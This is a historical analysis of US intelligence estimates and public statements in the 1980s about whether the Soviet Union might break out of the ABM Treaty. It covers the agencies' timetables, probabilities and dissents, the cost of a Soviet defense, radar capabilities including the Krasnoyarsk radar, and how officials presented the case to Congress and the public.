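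The timetable shows how soon a nationwide defense could be finished if Soviet leaders decided immediately to build one, while the percentage is the chance that they would decide to. The timetable alone therefore doesn't show that the agencies expected such a defense by the early 1990s. The chance of that is the chance that Soviet leaders decide in time, multiplied by the chance that the program then keeps to schedule. For example, if there is a 20 percent chance that they decide in time and an even chance that the program then keeps to the pace of Force B, the chance of a finished defense on that schedule is 10 percent.

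The figure was low mainly because the treaty suited the Soviet Union. It had limited American defenses while Soviet offensive forces grew. It also left Moscow with a defense and the United States without one, and had apparently slowed American research while Soviet research moved ahead. Breaking out might provoke the United States and its allies into a rapid military buildup that would wipe out Soviet gains in the 1990s. The agencies also thought the approaching end of Leonid Brezhnev's rule would make such a big decision harder. They didn't think cost alone would stop Soviet leaders who had concluded they needed the defense.

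Several intelligence chiefs disagreed with the 10 to 30 percent:

| Who | Chance that the Soviet Union would abandon the treaty in the 1980s | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | About 10 to 30 percent | The treaty's benefits probably outweighed the military gains from leaving |
| Army intelligence | 10 percent or less | The benefits far outweighed the gains, unless conditions changed substantially |
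| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research | "Unlikely," with no number | American industry could outbuild the Soviet Union, and leaving would have political costs in Western Europe |
| DIA | No number, but the main text might understate the prospect | Soviet doctrine had always called for limiting damage, and the preparations were largely complete |

Army intelligence argued that arms control limits capped the number of American warheads the Soviet Union could face, so it could work out how much defense it needed. Abandoning the treaty would put that certainty at risk. The Army's analysts still thought a breakout more likely in the 1990s, because the Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defense and civil defense but had a serious gap in missile defense.

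The DIA argued that the reasons for Soviet restraint in 1972 no longer applied. Soviet interceptors had been inadequate then, and the Soviet Union had wanted to keep American missile silos undefended while it built the missiles to destroy them. By 1982 it had those missiles and a better ABM system. But the DIA's director declined to give a probability, saying the intelligence didn't allow anyone to weigh the motives with confidence.

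Army intelligence and the DIA both thought that the existing large radars were good enough and that a breakout could take only a few years. The Army's analysts even warned that Soviet deployment could, at least at first, outpace any American response. Yet the Army gave the lowest probability of a breakout in the document, while the DIA thought that the main text's estimate might be too low. An analyst could believe that the Soviet Union was able to break out quickly but had no good reason to.

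### The same dates, three and a half years later

The agencies returned to the subject in their regular estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict, 1982-92* (Director of Central Intelligence, 1983), completed that February, repeats the timetable, probability and dissents from October.

In April 1985 the agencies again wrote that significant ABM forces could be in place "by the late 1980s or early 1990s," but now only if the Soviet Union had already begun some of the necessary preparations. They added this condition in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1985). The Director's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) repeated the dates and the condition.

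The 1982 completion dates assumed a Soviet decision to build that year. By April 1986 the agencies still had no firm evidence of such a decision, so the dates should have moved later. If we restart the 1982 timetables from 1986, the 2,000-launcher defense is finished in 1997 under Force A, in 1994 to 1996 under Force B and in 1992 under Force C. Only Force C, which Air Force intelligence had found implausible, still gives a date in the early 1990s.

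The estimates made up the difference by assuming earlier preparations, and they had to assume more of them each year. The assumption wasn't unreasonable. By 1986 the Soviet Union was developing all the major components of a system it could deploy nationwide, and the agencies thought the production lines for the Moscow defense might supply a larger one. Factories could also have been stockpiling engagement radars indoors. But the agencies presented the preparations as an assumption, and a reader who remembered only the dates would have missed how much now depended on it.

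Meanwhile, the one ABM project that analysts could observe was running late. In the 1985 estimate, the agencies expected the modernized Moscow defense to be complete by about 1987. In the 1986 estimate, they expected it to be fully operational in 1988, but they left their date for a nationwide defense unchanged.

In 1986 the agencies did lower their estimate of the probability that a widespread deployment would begin in the 1980s, from 10–30 percent to roughly 10 percent, close to the Army's position in 1982. They gave more weight to the American response, particularly the possibility that a Soviet breakout might unite the United States and its allies behind the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense research program Reagan had announced in March 1983. If the Soviet Union did build a nationwide defense, the agencies now thought it more likely to wait for a new generation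 of equipment and start in the early to mid-1990s. The DIA dissented again, arguing that the main text might understate the danger and that Soviet leaders didn't need to wait for new equipment.

### Fifty billion rubles

*Soviet SDI Response Options* (November 1987), a study by the CIA's analysts of the Soviet economy, estimates what it would cost the Soviet Union to respond to SDI. One possible response was to extend its own defenses, and the intelligence agencies had projected that it could deploy up to 3,200 interceptors across the country over ten years. The paper uses that projection to illustrate costs and stresses that it is not forecasting such a program.

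They estimated that the interceptors and their smaller radars would cost about 50 billion rubles to buy at 1982 prices, more than the Soviet Union had spent on equipment for all its strategic defenses, including air defense, in the previous ten years. Running the system would add billions of rubles a year.

In 1982 the agencies had estimated a smaller burden. Buying and operating 2,000 launchers for ten years would take about 25 percent of Soviet spending on strategic defense, or about 13 percent of spending on all strategic forces. A defense within the treaty limits would take about 5 percent of the first total and a little over 2 percent of the second. These shares include operating costs and the 1987 comparison doesn't, so the difference between them isn't an exact measure of how much the estimate rose.

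The CIA's analysts also calculated what the Soviet Union could afford. They assumed its economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year in the 1990s and defense would keep its 15 percent share. If other military spending stayed flat, about 185 billion rubles would be available over the decade to respond to SDI. If other military spending grew by 2 percent a year, only about 40 billion would be left, which isn't enough to buy the 3,200 interceptors.

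The projected pace works out to 320 interceptors a year, slightly more than the fastest version of Force B. As in 1982, the analysts expected radar production and launch-site construction to limit how fast the defense could be built, but they were now less confident that everything else would keep up.

One problem was producing enough interceptors. In 1982 the DIA had believed that the Soviet Union had "an adequate and expanding production base" for a nationwide defense. The CIA's analysts now thought that the Soviet Union probably couldn't make enough interceptors in ten years without more factory capacity. Converting production lines from air-defense missiles would take two to three years and could slow the modernization of Soviet air defenses. Building a new plant would take about five to seven years.

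Nuclear material was the other possible bottleneck. The agencies had ruled it out in 1982, but the CIA's analysts now thought it might limit the supply of warheads, depending on the warheads' design and on what other Soviet forces needed. If it did, a large deployment would take more than ten years.

The CIA's analysts didn't expect a big program to start before the Soviet Union's economic plan for 1991 to 1995, unless the United States committed itself to deploying advanced defenses within the next year or two. A major increase in weapons purchases had to fit into a five-year plan, and it would disrupt the one already in force. Soviet leaders would make the key decisions for the 1991 to 1995 plan between 1988 and 1990. A ten-year program that began in 1991 would end in about 2001, which fits the Pentagon's 1988 estimate of a date after 2000.

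## Could the radars already built have run a nationwide defense?

Factories, construction crews and money limited how fast the Soviet Union could break out, but the warning the United States would get depended more on whether the early-warning radars along the Soviet border could manage a nationwide battle. If they could, the Soviet Union already had, or would soon have, the part of a defense that was slowest to build and easiest to see. Otherwise, it first had to build four or five large radars in the interior, where the treaty prohibited them and satellites could photograph the work.

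Having to build several new radars would have made a breakout slower and harder to hide. Suppose American satellites had an even chance of finding any one new radar within a year of the start of construction. If crews started five at once, and the chances were independent, the satellites would miss all five that year only about 3 percent of the time. A Soviet government that relied on its existing border radars would avoid the risk of new construction being discovered.

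The question mattered most east of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had no battle-management radars. In the 1982 estimate, the CIA and the other agencies thought that Dog House and Cat House, the two large radars near Moscow, could support launch sites across much of the western Soviet Union, though probably only with help from other radars. The newer radar at Pushkino might have been one of these, but the analysts couldn't tell whether it would be able to search for targets at long range. If it could, it would fill gaps in the older radars' coverage and support launchers well beyond Moscow. Otherwise, it would be useful only for defending the capital.

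### Two views of the border radars

In October 1982 the CIA and its partners counted 15 older Hen House radars on the Soviet periphery and five new large phased-array radars, some still under construction. All the agencies agreed that these radars had the technical potential to supply tracking data to a widespread defense. They disagreed about whether the radars were in the right places and would survive long enough to be useful.

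The CIA's deputy director for intelligence and the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the United States could "quickly and easily" overcome a defense that depended on the border radars. These radars had few defenses and were easier to reach with aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles than radars in the interior. They also covered only the outward side, so a warhead from behind, perhaps from a submarine in a different ocean, could destroy a radar that had never detected it, even if there were many interceptors nearby.

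Their other objection was that the radars operated at low frequencies, which made them very susceptible to blackout, which occurs when a nuclear explosion leaves part of the atmosphere nearly opaque to radar. The CIA and the State Department therefore believed that a defense beyond the western Soviet Union would need a network of four or five new radars to have a chance against American missiles. They assumed the new radars would be inland, cover all directions and use a higher frequency.

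The DIA and Army intelligence disagreed with almost every point. They thought ballistic missiles would arrive much sooner than aircraft and cruise missiles, which were therefore unlikely to destroy the border radars in time to stop them from tracking the ballistic missiles. They argued that a radar in the interior was no safer from ballistic missiles than one on the border, and that the Soviet Union would probably put more interceptors around the border radars during a breakout, which would help protect them against attack from behind.

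The DIA and Army intelligence replied that blackout from nuclear bursts affects all radars, and that using it to disable the Soviet ones would be a major military operation. They also saw an advantage in having radars on the border, because explosions over the interior would not affect them and explosions used to defend them would not blind the engagement radars inland.

The DIA and the Army had the stronger argument about location. A large radar is a fixed building whose position the attacker knows, and placing it a thousand kilometers inland does little to protect it from a missile that can cross an ocean. But their answer on attacks from behind was incomplete, because extra interceptors help only if some radar detects the incoming warhead, and the border radar faces the other way. An engagement radar would have to detect the warhead on its own, and the agencies disagreed about whether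 the Soviet ones could.

Defending the border radars might also have blinded them. Soviet interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and any interceptors protecting a border radar would have exploded in the part of the sky it covered. The DIA and the Army had shown only that radars farther inland would escape the effects.

The agencies estimated that an attacker might still need hundreds of warheads to be highly confident of destroying all the radars in a direct attack. The attacker would need far fewer to open corridors by destroying only the radars that covered certain approaches. The Soviet Union would have had to reserve a considerable number of interceptors to defend the radars, leaving fewer for the targets the system was meant to protect.

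### What a low frequency gains and loses

Pechora-class radars reportedly operated at about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern battle-management radars. The table shows why this mattered by comparing two radars, one operating at 150 megahertz and the other at 1,500. Both have antennas 90 meters across, about the size of a Pechora-class receiver. The figures are rough, and the last row assumes a layer of ionized air that absorbs 5 percent of the higher-frequency signal on each crossing.

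| | 150 megahertz | 1,500 megahertz |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 2 meters | 20 centimeters |
| Antenna elements needed | About 8,100 | About 810,000 |
| Width of the beam 2,000 km away | About 44 km | About 4.4 km |
| Share of the signal left after crossing the ionized layer twice | About 0.0035 percent | About 90 percent |

A low frequency makes it cheaper to detect missiles at long range. Early warning requires a very large antenna, and a phased-array radar needs an antenna element roughly every half wavelength across its face. A wavelength ten times longer therefore requires only a hundredth as many elements. Warheads are also easier to detect at long wavelengths, because a warhead's narrow cone deflects short waves away from the radar but returns a stronger echo when the wave is about as long as the cone.

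The disadvantage is a wide beam. Its angle, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, or 2/90 for the low-frequency radar. At a distance of 2,000 kilometers, the beam is 44 kilometers wide. A radar can locate an object more precisely by comparing the echoes in neighboring beams. If this narrows the position to a tenth of the beam width, the low-frequency radar can locate a warhead to within about four kilometers, compared with less than half a kilometer for the high-frequency radar.

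A four-kilometer error is too large for guiding an interceptor but may be small enough for handing the target over to an engagement radar. Four kilometers spans about half a degree of sky for an engagement radar 400 kilometers from the warhead. That radar would have to search a somewhat larger area because the warhead's predicted path is also uncertain, but this is still far less work than searching the whole sector. Poor accuracy would do more harm when many objects arrive together, because the low-frequency radar would have trouble separating warheads from nearby decoys.

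Blackout is the more serious problem. Postol, a physicist who has studied Russian early-warning radars, describes how it works (Postol 2022). X-rays and gamma rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion knock electrons loose from the air 60 to 80 kilometers up. A radar wave crossing this layer gives energy to the electrons, and the signal fades because they lose that energy in collisions with air molecules.

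At radar frequencies this loss, measured in decibels, grows with approximately the square of the wavelength. A wave ten times as long suffers about a hundred times the loss, as if it had to cross the same layer a hundred times. If 95 percent of the high-frequency signal gets through, the share of the low-frequency signal that gets through is:

0.95^100 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent

The echo then crosses the layer again on its way back, leaving it with about 0.0035 percent of its normal strength. A radar's range varies with the fourth root of the echo's strength, so the low-frequency radar would keep only about 8 percent of its normal range, while the high-frequency radar would keep 97 percent.

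The explosion can be hundreds of kilometers from the radar. A beam aimed four degrees above the horizon enters the ionized layer about 540 kilometers away and leaves it about 120 kilometers farther. This helps explain why the CIA and the State Department thought that warheads exploding beyond the reach of Soviet interceptors could make a border radar useless for minutes to hours. A defense has only 10 to 20 minutes to work, so even a short blackout at the right moment could defeat it.

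The DIA and Army intelligence were right that all radars suffer from blackout, but a factor of a hundred is a big difference. Their point about the difficulty of the operation is stronger. An attacker has to explode warheads in front of each important radar shortly before the main attack arrives, and do it again if the air clears too soon. Neither country could test how well this would work, because both had given up atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963.

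### Could Flat Twin work alone?

The dispute would have been irrelevant if a nationwide defense could have worked without large radars. Flat Twin, the transportable engagement radar, was the obvious choice for such a defense.

The agencies thought a defense using Flat Twin could intercept nearly all the types of American warhead then in service if it had handover data and the warheads came without decoys or other penetration aids. Without handover data, Flat Twin would have had to find the warheads itself. A warhead moving at seven kilometers a second covers 400 kilometers in less than a minute, and scanning a wide stretch of sky would leave a small radar little of that time to track the target and guide an interceptor.

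The CIA's deputy director for intelligence concluded that a Flat Twin working alone would have virtually no practical ability to stop long-range missiles. Each site or defended region would need many of them to deal with warheads arriving at the same time from different directions.

The DIA and Army intelligence thought one Flat Twin could cover a useful sector by itself. Many defended regions wouldn't need protection from every direction, since missiles launched from the United States would arrive along a fairly predictable corridor. The agencies thought one radar could cover more than that corridor, and several with adjoining sectors could cover every direction from which a long-range missile might come.

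Both assessments allow for a nationwide defense with enough Flat Twins, but they differ on how many it would take. At an illustrative 30 radars a year, equipping 150 sites would take five years with one Flat Twin each and fifteen years with three each. In fifteen years, the Soviet Union could have built new large radars in the interior, even at the slow pace of construction at Pechora.

Doing without large radars would therefore have replaced one component that was slow to produce with another. It would still have had some advantage for a government that wanted secrecy, because factories can make Flat Twins indoors. But the substitution makes sense only if the DIA and the Army were right that one radar, or at most a few, would be enough for each region.

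The United States was working on warheads that could maneuver during reentry. The agencies thought that even with handover data, a site would need several Flat Twins to defend against two or more of these warheads arriving together, because a single radar might be unable to follow their different paths.

### Krasnoyarsk as a test case

After the Krasnoyarsk radar was discovered in July 1983, analysts had an actual inland radar to argue about. It might have been the first part of the interior network that the CIA and the State Department thought the Soviet Union would need.

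Although the radar was inland, it was a poor match because it lacked the all-round coverage and higher frequency they had assumed. The National Photographic Interpretation Center found that it faced northeast, across eastern Siberia. Its antennas leaned back at the same angle as those of the Hen House early-warning radars, which could track warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. A warhead passing overhead toward a target farther inland would have left the radar's view.

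In 1984 the intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment called "Implications of a New Soviet Phased-Array Radar." According to Gordon, CIA officials drafted it and the other agencies reviewed it. His sources in the administration said that it identified some of the radar's potential vulnerabilities. Kaplan (1985), in *Radar site in Siberia most critical pact breach*, described what was probably the same document, which the magazine *National Journal* had uncovered. According to Kaplan, the CIA concluded that Krasnoyarsk was not an ABM radar because it pointed the wrong way to track missiles launched from the United States, its frequency made it vulnerable to the effects of nuclear explosions, and it had only one face, while Soviet ABM radars had four.

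Intelligence officials told Kaplan that the radar was most likely meant to give warning of missiles from the northern Pacific, where the US Navy had begun to send its new Trident submarines. They thought the Soviet Union had built it so far inland because a site nearer the coast would have been in frozen tundra, where it would have been very hard to supply and maintain. Covering the same gap legally might also have taken two radars. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) likewise describes the radar as closing the final gap in Soviet missile-warning coverage.

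The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, published in March 1985, gave the public a far more alarming account. It described Krasnoyarsk as a possible "battle manager" that could direct interceptors toward warheads across much of Soviet Asia and check whether the warheads had been destroyed. But the radar had only one face, pointed northeast, so it could have done this for only part of that territory.

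Lawrence Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for Soviet strategic forces, made a narrower claim to a Senate hearing in June 1985. Gordon reported his testimony that tracking data from Krasnoyarsk could be used "to feed an ABM system" through other radars, which would direct the interceptors. This is compatible with the 1984 assessment, because a radar can pass on useful data without being fit to manage a battle. Gershwin added that this capability did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide defense. In the hearing record that Gershwin (1986) later sent to a superior, he calls such a defense an option the Soviet Union had carefully given itself, and denies that the agencies had ever judged it likely in the near term.

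After the hearing, Senator William Proxmire sent written questions to the CIA, and Robert Gates answered them as deputy director for intelligence. Gates had held that post since January 1982, so the dissents under that title in the 1982 estimate were his. In his reply, which became public in January 1986, he wrote that radars like Krasnoyarsk were vulnerable to direct attack and possibly to blackout. There would always be a question about whether an ABM system was worth having if it depended on "a few, potentially quite vulnerable facilities." He added that analysts disagreed about how suitable these radars were for battle management, and that the CIA remained concerned about the Soviet potential for a widespread defense.

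Gates (1986), then the second-ranking official at the CIA, said in *The Soviets and SDI*, a speech he gave in California that November, that large radars take years to build and that a network of them might allow the Soviet Union to "move rather quickly" to a nationwide defense. By then the Americans had counted nine new large Soviet phased-array radars, including three detected that year.

The speech and the letter to Proxmire are consistent, because a country can quickly build a defense that would fail in a war. But the audience in California got a different impression than Proxmire did. Gates acknowledged that the system would have "deficiencies" but didn't mention that its radars might be easy to destroy or blind.

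### What the visitors found

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group of Americans into the Krasnoyarsk site, the first Westerners to see it from the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) lists three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two outside scientists. They spent four hours there, saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs, and brought home samples of the concrete.

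The visitors thought the construction was shoddy. They judged that the radar needed at least two more years of work and would probably never be useful for missile defense. They found no reinforced walls or other protection against a nuclear blast, and most floors had windows. A radar meant to keep working through a nuclear war would need its own power supply and shielding to protect its electronics from the electromagnetic pulse of distant explosions. The site drew its power from outside, and the visitors saw no such shielding.

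The combination of windows, outside power and a low frequency is more persuasive evidence against a role in missile defense than the lack of blast protection. Each would have been an odd choice for a radar that had to work while nuclear weapons were exploding hundreds of kilometers away. The outside power is weaker evidence on its own, because the site was unfinished and crews could have added generators later. Thicker walls would have been much harder to add, but no wall can save a large radar from a warhead that explodes close by, so a lack of blast protection would not by itself rule out that role.

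The State Department's spokesman, Charles Redman, warned against drawing conclusions from a single visit at a time when the Soviet Union wanted good publicity, and said that nothing the visitors had reported changed the American view that the radar violated the treaty. He was right about the treaty, which restricted where a country could put an early-warning radar, however badly it was built. The congressmen's claim that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time" was weaker, because what they had seen was good evidence about the radar's military value but had little bearing on whether it was legal.

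### If the Soviet Union struck first

Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, was the best-qualified of the visitors to judge the radar. He thought it was most likely meant for early warning and would be only marginally good at it. *Radar enigma*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, accepted this description and argued that a marginal radar might be enough. Soviet military writing emphasized surprise. If the Soviet Union attacked first, the radar would have to deal only with whatever the United States could still launch, and would need to work for only a few minutes.

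This is a serious argument, and it resembles one the intelligence agencies made in 1982. They wrote that attacking the radars would be harder for an American force that a Soviet first strike had already weakened and disorganized.

Suppose, as a rough example, that the United States has 8,000 warheads and needs 300 of them to destroy the Soviet radars. In a full attack, that is less than 4 percent of the force, a small share to use for crippling the defense. If only 2,000 warheads survive a Soviet first strike, the same 300 are 15 percent of what is left, and commanders may no longer be able to make them arrive before the rest.

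The CIA and State Department's argument holds up well for a full and well-coordinated American attack. The United States could have destroyed or blinded the key radars, both on the border and inland, before most of its warheads arrived. The exception is their claim about aircraft and cruise missiles, which would usually have arrived too late to help the ballistic missiles get through.

The arguments about direct attack and attack from behind are much weaker after a Soviet first strike, because both kinds of attack require having warheads to spare and getting them to the right place in the right order. Krasnoyarsk's lack of blast protection also matters less, since fewer warheads would be aimed at it.

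The blackout argument weakens less. The radars' low frequency would be an equal handicap whoever struck first, and one well-placed explosion might disable a radar for long enough. American submarines at sea, the part of the force most likely to survive, could have supplied the warheads. But the timing would still have been difficult, particularly for crews who had lost contact with their commanders.

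A first strike would also not fill the gaps in the radars' coverage. Border radars would still lose track of warheads that had passed over them, and they couldn't observe whether interceptors over the interior had hit. The Soviet Union could have accepted these gaps more easily if it expected a few hundred scattered warheads instead of several thousand arriving together.

Soviet leaders would have had to be confident of all this before they started a war. Their first strike had to succeed, and the United States had to hold its fire until the strike was over. If American commanders launched their missiles on warning, the radars would face an attack much closer to full size. The agencies thought that the mere possibility of losing a radar to a few warheads would make Soviet planners less confident in the whole system.

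The amount of warning depended on what the defense was for. A defense against a full American attack required better radars than the Soviet Union had, and building them would have taken years of visible construction. But the radars already on the border might have been good enough to blunt a weak retaliation, so the United States could no longer count on new radar construction to reveal that a breakout had begun.

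## What did the Pentagon and the White House tell the public?

While the intelligence agencies argued in secret about the radars, the Reagan administration told the public that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide missile defense. Officials worded their claims fairly carefully, and most of the facts they cited matched the classified estimates. But they did not say how likely the agencies thought a breakout was, how much the agencies disagreed, or how poorly the defense might have worked.

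### How the charge grew

The Pentagon based the first *Soviet Military Power* on briefings for NATO defense ministers and published it in 1981, after months of declassifying intelligence. In January 1984 the White House began sending Congress reports on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. An interagency committee prepared them in secret and public versions, according to *Report on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a memo Carlucci wrote as Reagan's national security adviser.

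The White House did not at first accuse the Soviet Union of working toward a nationwide missile defense. Reagan (1984) listed seven matters of concern, and only one involved the ABM Treaty. It was the Krasnoyarsk radar, which he said "almost certainly" violated the treaty.

In a message to Congress on February 1, 1985, Reagan (1985) called the radar a definite violation and said the government was concerned about "Soviet preparations for a prohibited territorial ABM defense." The accompanying report presented such preparations only as a possibility. Gertz quoted its finding that Soviet activities suggested the country "may be preparing" such a defense.

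The cautious version became standard, and the 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power* used almost the same words. The Pentagon added that the Soviet Union could deploy its new ABM system within ten years at sites built "in months instead of years," and that its large radars "appear to be designed" to support a widespread defense.

In October 1985 the Pentagon and the State Department published the fullest version of the case, a booklet called *Soviet Strategic Defense Programs*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Secretary of State Shultz signed the preface. The booklet calls Soviet ABM activities "more significant - and more ominous" taken together than separately. In a top-secret memo to the director of the CIA, *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, Gershwin (1986) called the booklet "really quite good."

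Gershwin thought even more highly of a speech from that June, in which Nitze said that Soviet activities "could provide them the basis" for a nationwide defense. That phrase is about Soviet capability, while "may be preparing" is also about intent.

Some members of Congress wanted stronger language, and Senator Steve Symms asked Reagan to call the preparations a clear-cut violation (Symms, *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*). Reagan kept to "may be preparing" in both of his 1987 reports. By February 1991 the tone had softened, and Bush told Congress that American insistence on compliance was having a positive effect (Bush 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*).

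### Five activities and one conclusion

The March 1987 report contains a detailed statement of the charge. In it, Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, attributed his concern to "the totality" of Soviet ABM-related activities. The report has a separate finding on each of five activities:

| Activity | Why it mattered | Finding in March 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Could track warheads from a site in the interior | Violation |
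| Movable ABM radars and other components | Crews could set up a site in months | Evidence ambiguous; potential violation |
| Operating air-defense equipment during ABM tests | Could help turn air defenses into missile defenses | Evidence not sufficient for a full assessment; probable violation |
| Newer air-defense missiles | Might stop some long-range missiles | Evidence insufficient |
| Faster reloading of ABM launchers | Each launcher could fire more than once | Evidence ambiguous |

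Only the first was an outright violation. But all five findings end with nearly the same sentence, that this and other activities suggest the Soviet Union may be preparing a nationwide defense. Reagan therefore used even the air-defense missiles, on which the evidence was insufficient, to support that conclusion.

In December, Reagan (1987) reported another violation in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*. He wrote that parts of a Flat Twin radar and a van with other ABM equipment had been found at an electronics plant in Gomel, about 550 kilometers southwest of Moscow, where the treaty didn't allow them for any purpose. But he conceded that they were probably not there to defend Gomel.

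Advocates of an American missile defense also often raised concerns about the Soviet production line for interceptors, though neither 1987 report contains a separate finding on it. The treaty limited how many interceptors each country could deploy but, as Reagan acknowledged, not how many it could build and store. The Soviet Union could therefore shorten a breakout by building interceptors in advance, without violating the treaty.

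There is nothing wrong with combining weak pieces of evidence. How far they add up depends on how much more likely each one is if a country is preparing a nationwide defense than if it isn't. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that preparations are under way, which is odds of 1 to 9. If each of the five activities is twice as likely when a country is preparing, and they are independent of one another, the odds become:

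(1/9) × 2^5 = 32/9, or about 78 percent

If each activity is only 1.2 times as likely, the result is much less alarming:

(1/9) × 1.2^5 = 0.28, or about 22 percent

The lower figure is easier to defend, because most of the activities had another explanation. The Soviet Union was modernizing the Moscow defense, as the treaty allowed, which could explain the work on reloading. It was also improving its air defenses to counter new American bombers and cruise missiles. Krasnoyarsk filled a gap in its early-warning coverage, as Weinberger and Shultz's booklet acknowledges. One program could also produce several of the activities, so they weren't independent.

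The movable components were the hardest to explain innocently, because the Soviet Union had little obvious need for ABM sites that crews could set up in months. It was permitted only one site and was already putting the launchers there in silos.

### The radars as a foundation

Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for arms control policy, argued that large radars were the foundation of a nationwide defense because they took so long to build. Reagan made this argument officially in his 1987 reports. He wrote in March that large phased-array radars had "always been considered to be the long lead-time elements" of such a defense. Hamm had made the same point for the Heritage Foundation in August 1983, within weeks of the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, and had urged the administration to publicize what the Soviet Union was doing.

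A government that wanted to break out quickly would have reason to build the slowest part first. In March 1987 Reagan reported that work had begun on three more large radars, which would increase the total by half. He accepted that their locations complied with the treaty but was concerned that they would cover some of the same areas as existing radars.

But a government that wanted only early warning would also have built large radars. Overlapping coverage is useful for early warning too, because without it, a single broken radar could leave a country without warning of missiles from one direction. Under the agencies' 1982 timetables, most of the delay would have remained even if the large radars had been built first.

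In December 1987 Reagan added that the layout of the radars closely resembled that of the American Safeguard system. The comparison was fair, but in Safeguard the missile site radar managed the battle, not the long-range radar. The resemblance therefore supported the view that Soviet border radars could supply handover data, but not that they could manage a battle.

*Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations*, a secret Pentagon paper from late 1988, shows how this distinction dropped out of the public case. Carlucci, by then defense secretary, sent it to the White House. Each paragraph has its own classification. An unclassified paragraph states that large radars are the long-lead part of a nationwide defense. The next paragraph, classified secret, records that the agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would deploy a defense that relied on these radars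 for battle management. The DIA thought all nine new radars outside Moscow would be suitable.

Officials could therefore quote the argument freely but not the disagreement about it. The secrecy may have been justified, since Soviet planners could have learned from an account of the dispute which weaknesses the Americans saw in Soviet radars. But Gates's letter to Senator Proxmire had made the disagreement public in January 1986, so secrecy doesn't fully explain why officials kept leaving it out.

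In another secret paragraph, the Pentagon paper goes further, saying that the first sites of the new ABM system could be ready about two months after crews broke ground and that the Soviet Union might deploy a nationwide defense "with little or no prior warning." The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a nationwide defense would have needed many sites.

### The case for SDI

The idea of publicizing Soviet missile defenses to support an American program is older than the charge. In October 1983, seven months after Reagan announced SDI, a team of outside experts reported to the Pentagon on how defenses might fit into American strategy, in *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*. Their director, Hoffman (1983), thought the Soviet Union was better prepared than the United States to deploy a widespread defense and likely to do so whenever it saw an advantage. He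 rejected the common assumption that the United States alone would decide whether anyone deployed one. He warned that the public would probably blame the United States for starting another round of the arms race unless people were "kept aware" of Soviet activities.

Hoffman's advice shows that officials had a reason to emphasize the threat besides informing the public. It doesn't show that they invented the later charge, and Krasnoyarsk was a real radar in a forbidden place. According to Gertz, critics accused the administration of using the violations to prepare for treaty changes that would permit SDI.

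Weinberger and Shultz's booklet openly presents SDI as a response to Soviet programs and as a deterrent to any quick expansion of Soviet missile defenses. It also covers Soviet research on lasers and particle beams at length. It names Soviet scientists who had worked on weapons and then signed a public letter against SDI, including Yevgeny Velikhov, a leading figure in laser research.

The dates make SDI an awkward response to a breakout, however. According to the booklet, the Soviet Union might be able to defend important targets across the country by the early 1990s. SDI would only provide the knowledge needed to decide whether to develop a defense, and possibly not before the early 1990s. If both dates were right, the United States would be deciding whether to develop a defense at about the time the Soviet Union finished building its own.

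SDI could still have discouraged a breakout by making Soviet leaders fear a race they might lose. The intelligence agencies found this plausible, and in 1986 it was one reason they lowered their estimate of the odds of a breakout. But if deterrence failed, the United States would have needed a quicker response than SDI. Hoffman recommended making American missiles better at getting through defenses, and the Pentagon's 1988 list of possible responses to Soviet violations included a program of advanced penetration aids.

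In his memo of October 16, 1986, Gershwin called the effort to publicize Soviet defenses "a general failure." The CIA's leaders had asked him how to add to the material already available to the public. He replied that there was plenty of good material and that the administration was hardly using it. Three days before the memo, in a televised speech defending SDI after the summit in Iceland, Reagan had mentioned Krasnoyarsk only briefly.

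He wrote that the booklet had gone over "with a dull thud" and compared the campaign to showing a major television advertisement once and wondering why it hadn't worked. He thought a new booklet might not help, partly because the Pentagon "just doesn't have the credibility needed." He suggested a presidential address with charts and aerial photographs, or another unclassified briefing to Congress by himself and Gates. He thought critics might accuse them of politicizing intelligence by releasing it selectively, but that the accusation would be unjustified.

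Gershwin described the published material as largely complete, and the memo doesn't show him asking anyone to say something false. But he was a senior intelligence officer advising on how to sell a policy, and he wanted one draft on technology transfer to have "a tougher tone." The risk he identified was real, because a public case can mislead by omission even when each detail is accurate.

The administration persuaded Congress that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty. In 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that called the radar a clear violation and urged its dismantling, and the House voted 416 to 0 that it broke the treaty. Members could support either measure without believing that the Soviet Union was going to build a nationwide defense.

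### Interceptors in a warehouse

Five days after Gershwin's memo, the Heritage Foundation published *While Opposing Reagan's SDI Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* (1986), which described the danger much more dramatically. Heritage was a conservative think tank that wanted the United States to deploy a missile defense as soon as possible. Its analyst Kim Holmes asked what would happen if the Soviet Union began deploying large numbers of interceptors and radars that it had "secretly manufactured and hidden in warehouses." The Soviet Union could connect them to the large radars it already had, while the United States would need years to build its own defense.

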